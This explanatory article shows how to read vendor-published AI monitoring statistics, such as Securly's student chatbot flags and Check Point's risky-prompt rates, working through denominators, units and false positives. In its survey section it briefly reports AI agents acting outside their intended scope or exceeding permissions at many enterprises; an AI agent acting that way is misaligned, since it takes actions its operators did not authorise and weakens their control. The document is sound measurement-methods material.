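# How to read AI incident rates from monitoring vendors that do not disclose denominators or precision

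## What is a flag rate?

Schools and companies use monitoring software to watch what people type into AI tools such as ChatGPT. The software flags, or marks, each text that seems to match a concern on its list, such as self-harm or bullying in a school or leaks of confidential data in a company. The firms that sell the software add up the flags across their customers and publish a flag rate, which is the number of flagged units divided by the number of monitored units. A unit may be a single prompt (the text a user sends to the tool), a whole conversation or something else.

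Two such rates reached the press in 2026. Securly, an American company that sells web filtering and safety monitoring to schools, analysed about 1.2 million student conversations with chatbots. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) put the share with signs of self-harm, violence or bullying at about 2%. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) gave this as roughly 1 in 50 interactions. The other rate comes from the cybersecurity company Check Point, whose figures in *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (Gibson, 2026) show that about 1 in 35 prompts employees sent to generative AI tools in October 2026 carried a high risk of leaking sensitive data. Check Point Research (2025) had already published "1 in 35" for November 2025, with other values in between, so readers need the month to interpret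 the figure.

A reader can conclude from these numbers only that one vendor's software flagged about 2% of one kind of text at that vendor's customers, and that another vendor's software flagged about 3% of another kind. Most readers want to know how many incidents there were, such as students in danger or secrets leaked. An incident is an event that a competent reviewer, applying a stated definition, confirms as harmful or as a breach. Neither vendor's report gives the number of flags that a reviewer confirmed in this way.

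### From an event to a headline

Securly calculated its "1 in 50" figure in several steps, and a different choice at any of them would have produced a different number.

Students do some of their AI use on phones and home computers that a school's software never reaches. Securly's data cover school-issued devices in 1,312 districts that had switched on its AI dashboard. The safety flags come from a smaller group of schools that also use Securly Aware, which scans students' online activity for signs of bullying, self-harm and violence. Securly does not state how many of the districts or conversations this group accounts for.

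Within the monitored part, a detector usually scores the text by how closely it resembles what the vendor is looking for. To judge the score, an outsider would need to know which examples the vendor trained the detector on and how it performed on texts that people had already labelled. Securly's report includes neither. The age of the detector matters too. Klein reported that Securly flagged 2% of AI interactions as potentially unsafe but only 0.4% of web searches. Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, said it was too early to explain the gap, noting that the company had spent many years refining its detection for searches while its work on AI conversations was brand new. Students may well confide in chatbots more than in search engines, but an untuned detector would also raise the rate, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

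A detector flags text when its score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. A lower threshold catches more real incidents but also flags more harmless text. Check Point's October figures illustrate how much a vendor's cutoff can affect the reported rate. The company rated 2.9% of prompts high risk and found that another 12% included information that could be sensitive. Reporting both groups together would have made the headline rate about 1 in 7. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) defines high-risk prompts as those that include sensitive corporate, personal or regulated data shared with external AI services. The definition does not specify how to separate sensitive data from data that could be sensitive.

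A person may or may not then review the flag. Securly treats a flag as a candidate for review, defining a flagged conversation as one that potentially involves a safety or wellness concern and "may need intervention". Its launch announcement, *Popular School Safety Platform Launches First Comprehensive Student AI Transparency Solution*, describes flagging prompts and responses that "warrant human analysis". Some flags clearly did. One student had asked a chatbot for help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, and Securly uncovered the student's identity and district officials learned of the safety issue. Overall figures are missing for how many flags a person read and how many that person upheld.

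A flag rate depends on how the vendor counts flags and what it divides them by. If a student sends the same worrying prompt five times, the vendor can count one flag or five, and it can include or exclude tests that the school's own staff run on the system. Securly's 2% matches 24,174 flagged prompts divided by 1,196,304 conversations, so the numerator and denominator use different units. An update, Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), again gave about 2%. The data leakage chapter of Check Point's annual report gives rates by region and by industry, but neither the numerator nor the total number of prompts for any of them.

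The last stage is publication, where the same number can be presented as measuring something different. Check Point promoted its annual report, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), on a web page with the headline "1 in 17 AI Prompts Carry Serious Data Exposure Risk". In the report, 1 in 17 is the rate for business services, the highest of the ten industries listed. The global average was 3.45%, or about 1 in 29, and the rate for information technology companies was 0.65%.

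The description of Securly's figure changed in a similar way after publication. Klein wrote of red flags that students "might be involved" in violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. A day later, *School districts see tech costs rise as data centers expand* (2026), in SmartBrief's newsletter for educators, reported that 1 in 50 interactions suggested "involvement in violence". It left out self-harm, bullying and the word "might".

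Klein's article reports a second number from the same data less accurately. It opens with the claim that roughly one in five interactions involved "cheating, self-harm, bullying, and other problematic behaviors". The one in five are conversations with at least one deflection, Securly's word for a student prompt that the system blocks or redirects because it breaks the district's policy. About 95% of those conversations were attempts to get schoolwork done. The categories that Securly lists for the rest range from games to gambling and don't include self-harm or bullying.

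### Flags, incidents and errors

The terms for a detector's mistakes come from medical testing and statistics, and are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a detector reads 10,000 units, of which 50 are true incidents. The example's numbers are invented, and chosen to give a flag rate of 1 in 50.

| | Incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
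| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Five quantities follow from it:

- The flag rate is the share of all monitored units that the detector flags: 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.
- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all units that are truly incidents, flagged or not: 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true incidents that the detector flags: 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that the detector flags: 160 out of 9,950, or about 1.6%.
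- Precision is the share of flags that are true incidents: 40 out of 200, or 20%.

Here the flag rate is four times the base rate, so a newspaper that turned "1 in 50 flagged" into "1 in 50 dangerous" would overstate the problem fourfold. This would happen even though the detector is respectable by ordinary standards, finding four in five incidents and wrongly flagging less than 2% of harmless text.

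The false-positive rate causes the most confusion. A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as having a false-positive rate of 1.6%, even though 160 of its 200 flags, or 80%, are wrong. Many people would take the 1.6% to mean that only one or two flags in a hundred are wrong. Both percentages count the same 160 mistakes, but the 1.6% is a share of the 9,950 harmless units and the 80% is a share of the 200 flags. Because harmless units outnumber incidents by 199 to 1, even 1.6% of them is far more than the total number of incidents. Press reports often confuse the two percentages, and the phrase "false positives" could refer to either. To interpret such a percentage, a reader needs to know what the vendor divided by. A school counsellor who has to open the alerts needs the share of flags that are false, which is 100% minus the precision.

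A vendor's count also leaves out the ten incidents in the second row, because the detector did not flag them. Someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged text to find them. So a flag rate can be too high as a measure of incidents because it includes the 160 false positives and, at the same time, too low because it misses these 10. A vendor that publishes only "1 in 50" has disclosed the ratio of two of the nine numbers in the table.

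### Telemetry, surveys and case collections

The Securly and Check Point figures both rest on telemetry, meaning records that a vendor's product collects automatically as customers use it. Even a flawed telemetry rate divides one machine count by another, though the second may appear only in the vendor's files. Many of the percentages quoted alongside such rates don't come from telemetry, and headlines don't always make this clear.

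Some incident rates come from surveys of managers. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a finding by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, that AI agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of enterprises. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software. The 65% is a share of 202 survey respondents. According to the sponsor's press release, Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, they were IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly seven points either way.

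The figure counts enterprises, so a company whose agents took a million actions in a year and went out of scope once counts the same as a company whose agents do so every day. An out-of-scope action also does not necessarily cause damage. Of the respondents, 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation, and about 36% reported a near miss that somebody caught in time. TechInformed noted that just over a third reported no *known* out-of-scope action. The word "known" matters because about 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, which makes it hard to know what those agents did.

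Survey figures depend heavily on wording. When the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked about agents exceeding their permissions, only 8% of respondents said this never happens, so it could happen at the organisations of as many as 92%, well above EMA's 65%. Two figures from Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing AI agents, differ even more. In the earlier one, reported in CIO Dive (2026), 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past twelve months. DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) gives the November 2026 figure as 52% of 900 technology leaders in the UK and US, for incidents their organisations had experienced, and doesn't mention suspected ones. A suspected incident is closer to a flag than to a confirmed event, so the change in wording may explain much of the drop. Different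 respondents or a real improvement might also explain some of it.

The November survey also has two results that seem inconsistent. In the past year, 52% of respondents had an agent-related incident by their own report, but 58% had at some point revoked an agent's access during a live security incident. Both can be true if some respondents were thinking of older incidents, or of ones that an agent did not cause. They may also have understood the questions differently.

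Surveys and telemetry can seem to contradict each other when they measure different things. Check Point counted at least one high-risk prompt in October at 90% of the organisations that use generative AI regularly. In a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers commissioned by BlackFog, another security company, 47% said they had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*). Averaging the two figures would make no sense, because Check Point's counts organisations with at least one flagged prompt in a month, while BlackFog's counts managers who knew about an exposure and regarded it as one. The difference between them could come from leaks that managers never noticed, flagged prompts that weren't leaks, or differences between the two groups of companies.

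Case collections have no denominator. ChatSee, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says on its website, *AI Runtime Feedback for Enterprise AI Systems*, that hallucination (a model making things up) accounts for under 10% of the enterprise AI failures it observed, across more than 10,000 events. This share of failures would be the same whether the 10,000 failures occurred among 100,000 uses of AI, a failure rate of 10%, or among a billion, a rate of 0.001%. The collection may help an engineer decide which kinds of failure to look at first, but it cannot show how often AI fails.

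Even the share depends on what the collector can detect. ChatSee's examples of failures include badly formatted output, duplicates and drift in an agent's tone. Software can spot a formatting error with near certainty, but recognising an invented fact requires knowing the truth. Hallucinations will therefore appear rare in a collection that misses many of them.

Every company named here sells a remedy for the problem it measures or pays others to measure. Securly's blog post *The K-12 AI Safety Gap* cites the one-in-five figure as a reason adults need visibility into students' AI use, which Securly sells. Eight days after Klein's article, the same data appeared in Education Week's *AI in Schools* (2026), a webinar the newspaper labelled as sponsor content. These companies benefit commercially from large, alarming numbers, which is a good reason to ask for the counts behind them. Their commercial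 interest does not make the numbers false, and Wincup herself drew attention to the 80% of conversations that stayed within district policy. The vendors also hold records that outside researchers lack. Most other research on students' AI use relies on self-reports, and Jeremy Roschelle of Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, found Securly's data "fascinating" because they record what students actually type.

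## What counts as one interaction?

If a student sends a chatbot five prompts and gets five replies, monitoring software may count one interaction, five or ten. Cato Networks' *AI Security for End Users*, the guide to a product that monitors employees' chatbot use, treats each prompt as one interaction, which gives five. GoGuardian's manual, *Review AI Activity with Prompt Visibility*, uses the term in two ways. The "Total Interactions" figure at the top of GoGuardian's screen adds up prompts and responses, which gives ten, while the table below it counts the whole conversation as one interaction. A rate such as "1 in 50 interactions" therefore means little until the vendor states its unit of analysis, which is what it counts as one interaction.

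"Conversation" is not much better defined. In *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues studied how teachers used SchoolAI, a chatbot platform for schools. They called a single message a prompt, a chat tab a thread, and an exchange on one topic a conversation, so one thread could hold several conversations. Their data had no times for individual messages, so deciding where one conversation ended and the next began took some judgment. In October 2024 the 4,422 teachers wrote more than 150,000 prompts in 15,643 threads, nearly ten per thread on average. Most threads were shorter than that, and a few had hundreds of prompts. The number of threads also depends on how teachers use tabs, since a month of questions asked in one tab counts as one thread but would count as dozens if the teacher kept opening new tabs.

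Securly's *AI Transparency Dashboard*, a guide for school administrators, defines the number of chats as the number of "chat instances". The definition does not specify whether a student who returns to the same chat the next day starts a new instance.

### The 2% in prompts and in conversations

Securly's 2% figure is 24,174 flagged prompts divided by 1,196,304 conversations, which 116,950 students held between 1 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. Three descriptions of that percentage are in circulation, and none matches this calculation.

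The summary at the top of Securly's report gives the figure as 2% "of AI prompts", which would be correct only if every conversation consisted of exactly one prompt. Further down, the report gives it as 2% "of flagged conversations across all platforms", which can't be right on any reading. If "flagged" means conversations with a deflection, of which Securly counted 241,519, the share would be 10%. Klein wrote of 1 in 50 interactions, which is correct if an interaction is a conversation and no conversation contained two flagged prompts, but the same article calls the 24,000 flagged items "queries". A sponsored article on the education news site K-12 Dive also used "two percent of all prompts" and described them as more than 24,000 "moments of potential crisis".

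A reader needs the number of prompts to calculate a rate per prompt. Securly evidently records prompts, since its dashboard displays total prompts for the students with the most deflections, but its report gives no total. Other collections of chats allow a rough guess. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. These averaged 4.62 turns, where a turn is a prompt with its reply. The same paper lists an average of 1.61 turns for WildChat, an older and larger collection.

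| Prompts per conversation | Where the assumption comes from | Flagged share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needed for "2% of prompts" to be true | 2.0% |
| 1.61 | WildChat | 1.3% |
| 4.62 | ShareChat | 0.44% |
| 9.6 | Teachers on SchoolAI | 0.21% |

None of these groups are students on school laptops, and people may be more likely to share long conversations than short ones. Still, the plausible answers span a factor of ten. The difference in units also weakens Securly's comparison of AI chats with web searches, since a search is a single query and a conversation may contain many.

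The share of conversations with a flag is also unknown. It is 2% if every flagged prompt came from a different conversation, but only 0.67% (8,058 conversations) if each flagged conversation contained three flagged prompts. Some clustering seems likely. Yan and colleagues scored messages for toxicity and found, on all five platforms, that conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, so the toxic material was concentrated in certain conversations. Distressed students also often send several worrying messages in a row.

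The unit of text a detector reads also affects the count. OpenAI describes signals of risk as sometimes subtle and "spread across messages", so software that reads prompts one at a time may find nothing in any of them, while software that reads the whole conversation flags it once. Some signals extend beyond the conversation. One student in Klein's article ran a series of web searches about nerves in the arm and then asked a chatbot about suicide. A reviewer would call that one incident, but a vendor could record one flag, or several across two products.

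### Flags from some districts, conversations from all

Securly ties its AI safety alerts to Securly Aware, so a conversation in a district without that product cannot produce a flag. The conversation still counts in the denominator, which covers all 1,312 districts with the AI dashboard, which Securly announced as free.

Dividing the flags from Aware districts by the conversations from all districts gives about 2 flags per 100 conversations. The rate within Aware districts would be about 4 per 100 if they produced half of the conversations, and about 8 per 100 if they produced a quarter.

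This error makes the rate too low, whereas calling conversations "prompts" makes it too high. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. If half the conversations took place in Aware districts and averaged 4.62 prompts each, the software flagged 0.9% of the prompts it scanned. If a quarter took place there and averaged 1.61 prompts each, it flagged 5%. Readers could work out the actual rate if the company also published the number of conversations in Aware districts and the number of prompts in those conversations.

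### Flag rates by platform

Securly lists conversations and flags for each chatbot but doesn't divide one by the other. Dividing them gives very different results. In May 2026 Securly updated the report to cover 138 days, which allows a second calculation.

| Platform | Conversations to February | Flags to February | Flags per 100 conversations | Same rate, data to April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 508,218 | 19,580 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
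| Gemini | 250,645 | 4,093 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Securly AI Chat | 334,244 | 438 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Other tools | 103,197 | 63 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

On the February figures, a conversation with ChatGPT was 29 times as likely to produce a flag as one with Securly's own chatbot (strictly, it produced 29 times as many flags). A school choosing a chatbot might take this as a safety ranking. Several explanations fit the numbers:

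- Students may take personal troubles to ChatGPT and use the school's chatbot for assigned work.
- They may be more guarded in a chatbot that carries the name of the monitoring company.
- Securly's chatbot may steer a conversation away from a worrying topic before the student writes anything that Aware would flag.
- Districts that use Securly AI Chat may be less likely to have Aware, in which case many of its conversations could never produce a flag.
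- Conversations may be longer on one platform than another, or Securly may split them into chat instances differently.
- The detector may work better on some platforms than others.

ShareChat ran the same detectors on messages from every platform. The share of user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool marked as toxic was lowest on Perplexity (1.3%) and highest on Grok (4.0%). It was higher on Gemini (3.8%) than on ChatGPT (2.8%), the reverse of the order in Securly's data, although conversations on those two platforms had similar average lengths, 4.92 and 5.28 turns. Toxicity among people who share their chats differs from distress among schoolchildren, so these figures don't rule out any explanation on the list.

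The row for other tools is especially suspect. Between the two reports it gained 1,906 conversations and 357 flags, which would mean nearly 19 flags per 100 new conversations, more than four times ChatGPT's rate. It seems more likely that Securly changed how it sorted the tools. The May footnote includes SchoolAI and Gemini in Google Docs, which the March footnote does not, though the March list of flags already had ten from SchoolAI.

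### Taking apart "one in five"

The fraction behind Klein's "one in five" is sounder because both of its numbers count conversations. Of 1,196,304 conversations, 241,519 (20.2%) had at least one deflection. The description is the problem, because it includes self-harm and bullying, while schoolwork alone accounts for 94.6% of Securly's breakdown. Excluding schoolwork leaves about 13,000 conversations, or 1 in 92 of all conversations. Excluding games too leaves about 7,200, or 1 in 165, for sexual content, firearms and hunting, gambling, drugs and hate combined.

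Bullying can add little to this. Securly's guide mentions it as a topic that can trigger a deflection, but the published categories add up to 99.8%, which leaves about 500 conversations for all unlisted topics, and rounding may account for all of them. Yet Securly wrote in a blog post that about one in five interactions involve "problematic behaviors like cheating or bullying". The flags for bullying and self-harm are in the other count, the 24,174. Even if no flagged prompt came from a conversation with a deflection, adding them would only raise the total from 20.2% to 22.2%, and schoolwork would still make up 19.1 of those percentage points.

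"Cheating" is also a guess about the student's purpose. Securly's example of a schoolwork deflection is a multiple-choice question about the principles of Puritanism. A student might paste that question from a graded test or a revision sheet. The software records only that the prompt broke the district's rule, which other districts may not have.

The May update adds a count of individual deflections, which the March report lacked. Securly recorded 2,784,132 deflections across 2,252,476 conversations, but they occurred in only 486,744 of those conversations, an average of about 5.7 each. A student who pastes in a 20-question worksheet one question at a time could get 20 deflections in a single conversation. The unit of counting also affects the 94.6% figure. Securly presents it as a breakdown of deflected conversations, while Klein describes it as a share of deflected queries. If Klein's wording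 is right, repetitive homework weighs more heavily in the breakdown than it would in a count of conversations, and the estimate of 1 in 92 is too low.

Counts of deflections also depend heavily on a school's settings. According to the K-12 Dive article, Ysleta, a district of 34,000 students in El Paso, cut its deflections from 46,000 a week to under 6,000 by redirecting students from unapproved AI tools to approved ones. That drop could have happened without any change in the students' intentions. The 1,454 districts in the May update together averaged about 141,000 deflections a week, so one district at Ysleta's earlier rate would account for about a third of the total.

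### The same data per student

The May counts can support quite different headlines. The update covers 193,603 students and 47,429 flags.

| Counted thing | Per 100 conversations | Per 100 students |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 1,163 |
| Conversations with a deflection | 22 | 251 |
| Deflections | 124 | 1,438 |
| Flags | 2.1 | 24 |

There were also 1.7 flags for every 100 deflections. A cautious writer could correctly report that Securly's software flagged about 2 prompts per 100 conversations, and an alarmed one that it raised one flag for every four students. The second figure doesn't mean that one in four students was flagged, because some students surely had more than one flag. If each flagged student had five on average, the flags came from about 1 student in 20. Only students in Aware districts can have flags, so the share of students flagged must be higher among those whose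 chats the software scanned than among all 193,603.

Rates per person also grow with time. Between the March report and the May update, flags per 100 conversations rose only from 2.0 to 2.1, but flags per 100 students rose from 21 to 24 because each student had had more time to produce one. A rate per student therefore needs a stated period, such as a week or a school year.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for both users and messages, and states the period. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the announcement, gives the estimates for signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania as about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. One would expect this sevenfold gap when a user sends many messages. Combined with the average number of messages per user, the two rates would also show how concentrated the messages with such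 signs are among a few users. If that average were 28 a week, 10,000 users would send 280,000 messages, of which 28 would contain such signs. Those 28 would come from 7 users, an average of four each.

### From activities to escalated cases

Securly Aware also scans searches, emails and documents, and the company reports on that wider monitoring in different units again. Securly's *2026 Student Safety and Wellness Trends Report* (2026) gives figures of 101.8 billion student activities, 13.8 million students protected by Aware, and 71,000 cases escalated by its On-Call team, analysts who check alerts for schools. The 71,000 cases come to about 0.7 per million activities, which sounds negligible, but also to one for every 194 students, or about eight in a high school of 1,500.

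Securly counted roughly 7,400 activities per student, most of which must be routine. A product that logs every web page will have a lower rate per activity than one that logs only searches, even if both find the same students. Bark's *Growing up digital* (2026), from a company that monitors children's accounts, also counts "digital activities", 11.1 billion of them across texts, emails and more than 30 apps. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), from another school monitoring firm, reports 482,203 incidents requiring a district's attention in nearly 6.9 billion pieces of student content. That is about 70 per million, a hundred times Securly's rate. But Gaggle's pieces of content and incidents may not match Securly's activities and escalated cases, so the hundredfold gap doesn't measure how the students differ.

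The figure "one in 194 students" needs careful reading even within Securly's own data, because the number of cases can differ from the number of students. Securly says its Aware software first flags an activity, then checks it against rules for quarantining content and generates an alert. The alert opens a new case or joins an existing one. One case may therefore contain many flags, and one student may have several cases over a year.

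The 13.8 million is probably the wrong denominator as well. It counts students on Aware, and On-Call is an add-on that some of their schools may not have. Where a district has it, staff choose which groups of students it covers, and Securly (2025) warns them that the service does not extend to new groups automatically. It can also be limited to certain times, such as evenings and weekends, and the school's own staff would presumably handle whatever comes in at other times. If On-Call covered a quarter of the students, there would be one case for every 49 students covered.

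On-Call analysts escalate an alert only when they think it warrants action, so the 71,000 escalated alerts have passed a human check that the AI flags may not have had. This alone could explain why Securly's AI data show 24 flags per 100 students, while its wider monitoring shows about half an escalated alert per 100. The two figures therefore don't show that chatbots bring out 50 times as much trouble as everything else students do online.

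### Steps, tool calls and sessions

The gap between units is wider with AI agents, because one instruction from a person can set off hundreds of actions. SyFI TraceLab's *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?*, an analysis of real records from two coding agents, distinguishes four units. A request runs from one user input to the agent's final response. A step is one call to the AI model within a request, and in each step the agent may make one or more tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file. A session is a continuous stretch of work that often covers several requests. A "task" could mean a request or a session, and a large task may take several sessions.

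Suppose a vendor reports that it flags 0.1% of an agent's steps, and a customer wants to know how many sessions will contain a flag. Let *p* be the chance of a flag at each step and *n* the number of steps. The chance that one step passes without a flag is 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent, meaning that a flag at one makes a flag at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flag in the session is then:

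1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor flags 1 step in 1,000, and flags are independent across steps, the chance that a 50-step session contains at least one flag is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. A vendor could describe the same agent as having flags in 1 step out of 1,000 or in about 1 session out of 20.

The formula also works for tool calls, where the result depends heavily on session length. In TraceLab's data, the median session had 23 tool calls. At a flag rate of 0.1% per call, a session of that length has a 2.3% chance of a flag. One session in ten had about 148 calls or more, which brings the chance to 14%, and one in a hundred had at least 1,262, which brings it to 72%. The longest sessions pulled the average up to 92.3 calls. Using that average in the formula gives 8.8%, nearly four times the figure for the median session, so a vendor needs the full distribution of session lengths to convert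 a per-call rate into a per-session rate.

The same arithmetic makes percentages of organisations almost uninformative. In Check Point's October figures, 2.9% of prompts were high risk and 90% of organisations had at least one such prompt. If prompts were independent, an organisation that sent only about 80 in the month would have a 90% chance of sending at least one high-risk prompt.

In practice, the steps in a session are not independent. An agent whose command is blocked may retry it and be flagged each time. Text that triggered the detector stays in the agent's working record, where the detector may scan it again at the next step. Some sessions are risky from the start because of what the user asked for, while most are harmless throughout. Risk can also change during a session. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. And if the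 software stops the agent at the first flag, the later steps never happen.

Dependence between steps can change the answer only within certain limits. Suppose each session has 50 steps and 0.1% of all steps are flagged. If no session has more than one flag, 5% of sessions are affected. If the flags fill entire sessions, only 0.1% are affected. The 4.9% from the formula is therefore close to the highest possible value. Since repeated flags within a session are common for the reasons above, the true share will usually be lower, and a customer can find it only by asking the vendor to count sessions directly.

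Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cannot reliably tell which requests from its business customers' software belong to the same session. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and used Claude to classify them. It estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, if every session had 50 actions, anywhere from 0.8% to 40% of sessions could include an irreversible action.

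Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to long pieces of work, as Anthropic acknowledges. If nine sessions have 10 calls each and a tenth has 910, the long session supplies 91% of the calls. If each short session contains one irreversible action, such actions make up 0.9% of calls and occur in 90% of sessions. If all nine occur in the long session, they still make up 0.9% of calls but occur in only 10% of sessions.

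## What can a flag rate show if its false positives are unknown?

Suppose a vendor counts the same unit throughout, divides by the right total and finds that its software flagged 2% of prompts. To estimate the base rate, meaning the share of prompts that are truly incidents, a reader would also need the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Securly's report gives neither.

### The flag-rate equation

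Each flag lands on either an incident or a harmless unit. Let π be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *a* the false-positive rate. Incidents are a share π of all units and the detector flags a share *s* of them, so correct flags make up π*s* of all units. The other 1 − π of units are harmless and the detector flags a share *a* of them, so false flags make up (1 − π)*a*. Adding the two gives the flag rate *f*:

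*f* = π*s* + (1 − π)*a*

In the earlier example of 10,000 units, the two parts were 0.4% and 1.6%, which add up to the flag rate of 2%.

The flag rate *f* is a weighted average of *s* and *a*, so it lies between them. A detector that works at all flags incidents more often than harmless units, so *a* cannot be higher than *f*. Check Point's software rated 2.9% of prompts as high risk, so it wrongly flagged at most 2.9% of harmless prompts. This limit is weak because it doesn't rule out that every flag was false.

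### Working back to the base rate

Rearranging the equation gives the base rate:

π = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same estimator for evaluations in which one language model grades another's answers.

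*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve of the tests, or 5.3%, were positive. In a separate validation study, a rapid test common in the region had detected 94.1% of infections and given a positive result for 1 of 32 uninfected people, a false-positive rate of 3.1%. Correcting for these errors cut the estimated share of people with HIV from 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-positive rate came from only 32 people. If two of them had tested positive instead of one, the false-positive rate would have been above 5.3% and the estimate would have been negative.

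The formula gives a negative base rate when the assumed false-positive rate is higher than the flag rate, and a base rate above 100% when the flag rate is higher than the assumed sensitivity. Either result means the assumed error rates don't fit the population, or the sample was small and the result is due to chance. Researchers sometimes replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when using the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model had wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so any measured share of similar pairs below 3.2% became an estimate of zero.

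The formula divides by zero if *s* equals *a*. In that case the detector flags the same share of units whatever the base rate, as a coin toss would, so its flag rate carries no information about incidents.

### One headline, four base rates

The table below applies the formula to a flag rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%. The counts are per 100,000 prompts, of which the detector always flags 2,000.

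| False-positive rate | Base rate | Precision | Incidents | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% | 2,500 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% | 1,266 | 1,013 | 987 |
| 1.9% | 0.13% | 5% | 128 | 102 | 1,898 |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

All four rows would produce the same headline, "1 in 50 prompts flagged". If there are no false positives, 1 in 40 prompts is an incident, which is worse than the headline suggests. If the false-positive rate is 2%, there are no incidents, and the customer's staff have 2,000 false alarms to investigate. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.9% cuts the implied base rate by nine-tenths.

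Sensitivity usually matters less than the false-positive rate. With the false-positive rate at 1%, lowering the sensitivity from 95% to 50% only raises the estimated base rate from 1.1% to 2.0%. The image-sharing company Pinterest found the same imbalance when it began using a language model to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views go to such content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's detections false. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a vendor reporting 2%, that threshold would be one wrongly flagged prompt in every 500 harmless ones.

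### Why a million prompts do not help

Securly cites 1.2 million and 2.25 million conversations in the titles of its two reports. Samples this large reduce random error. In a sample of a million independent prompts, a flag rate of 2% has a margin of error of about ±0.03 percentage points. Prompts from the same person are not independent, which widens the margin, but even a margin ten times as wide would be small compared with the table's range of 0% to 2.5%.

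A larger sample reduces random error because chance variations tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a detector's systematic error. If the detector flags essays about Macbeth as threats of violence, ten times as many essays will produce ten times as many false flags, and the flag rate will be as wrong as before.

The size of the labelled sample on which the vendor measured the error rates matters more than the number of prompts monitored. Suppose the detector flagged 10 of 1,000 prompts that people had checked and found harmless. The true false-positive rate then probably lies between 0.5% and 1.8%. With a flag rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%, the base rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.8%, and monitoring another million prompts would not narrow that range. Dobi and colleagues report a similar limit at Pinterest, where labelling more items does not make the estimate more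 trustworthy if the weak point is the quality of the labelling decisions.

A weak detector makes the correction unstable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces this to the denominator, *s* − *a* (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate), because a small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate shifts the estimated base rate by 0.13 points if sensitivity is 80%, and by 0.53 points if it is 20%.

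### Accuracy in a test and precision in use

A vendor may answer questions about false flags with an accuracy figure from a test. Such figures often come from a balanced test set, in which about half of the examples are incidents. There is a practical reason for building tests this way, since 1,000 prompts drawn at random might contain only one or two incidents, too few to measure sensitivity. But precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

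precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*a*)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic faces. The best single detector and an ensemble of several detectors both classified 94.7% of the faces correctly, so a buyer who saw only their accuracy would think them equally good. However, the single detector wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the real faces, while the ensemble wrongly flagged 6.6%. If just 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

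*PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives similar calculations for detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override an AI system's instructions. The table shows the precision four detectors would have if incidents made up 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the material.

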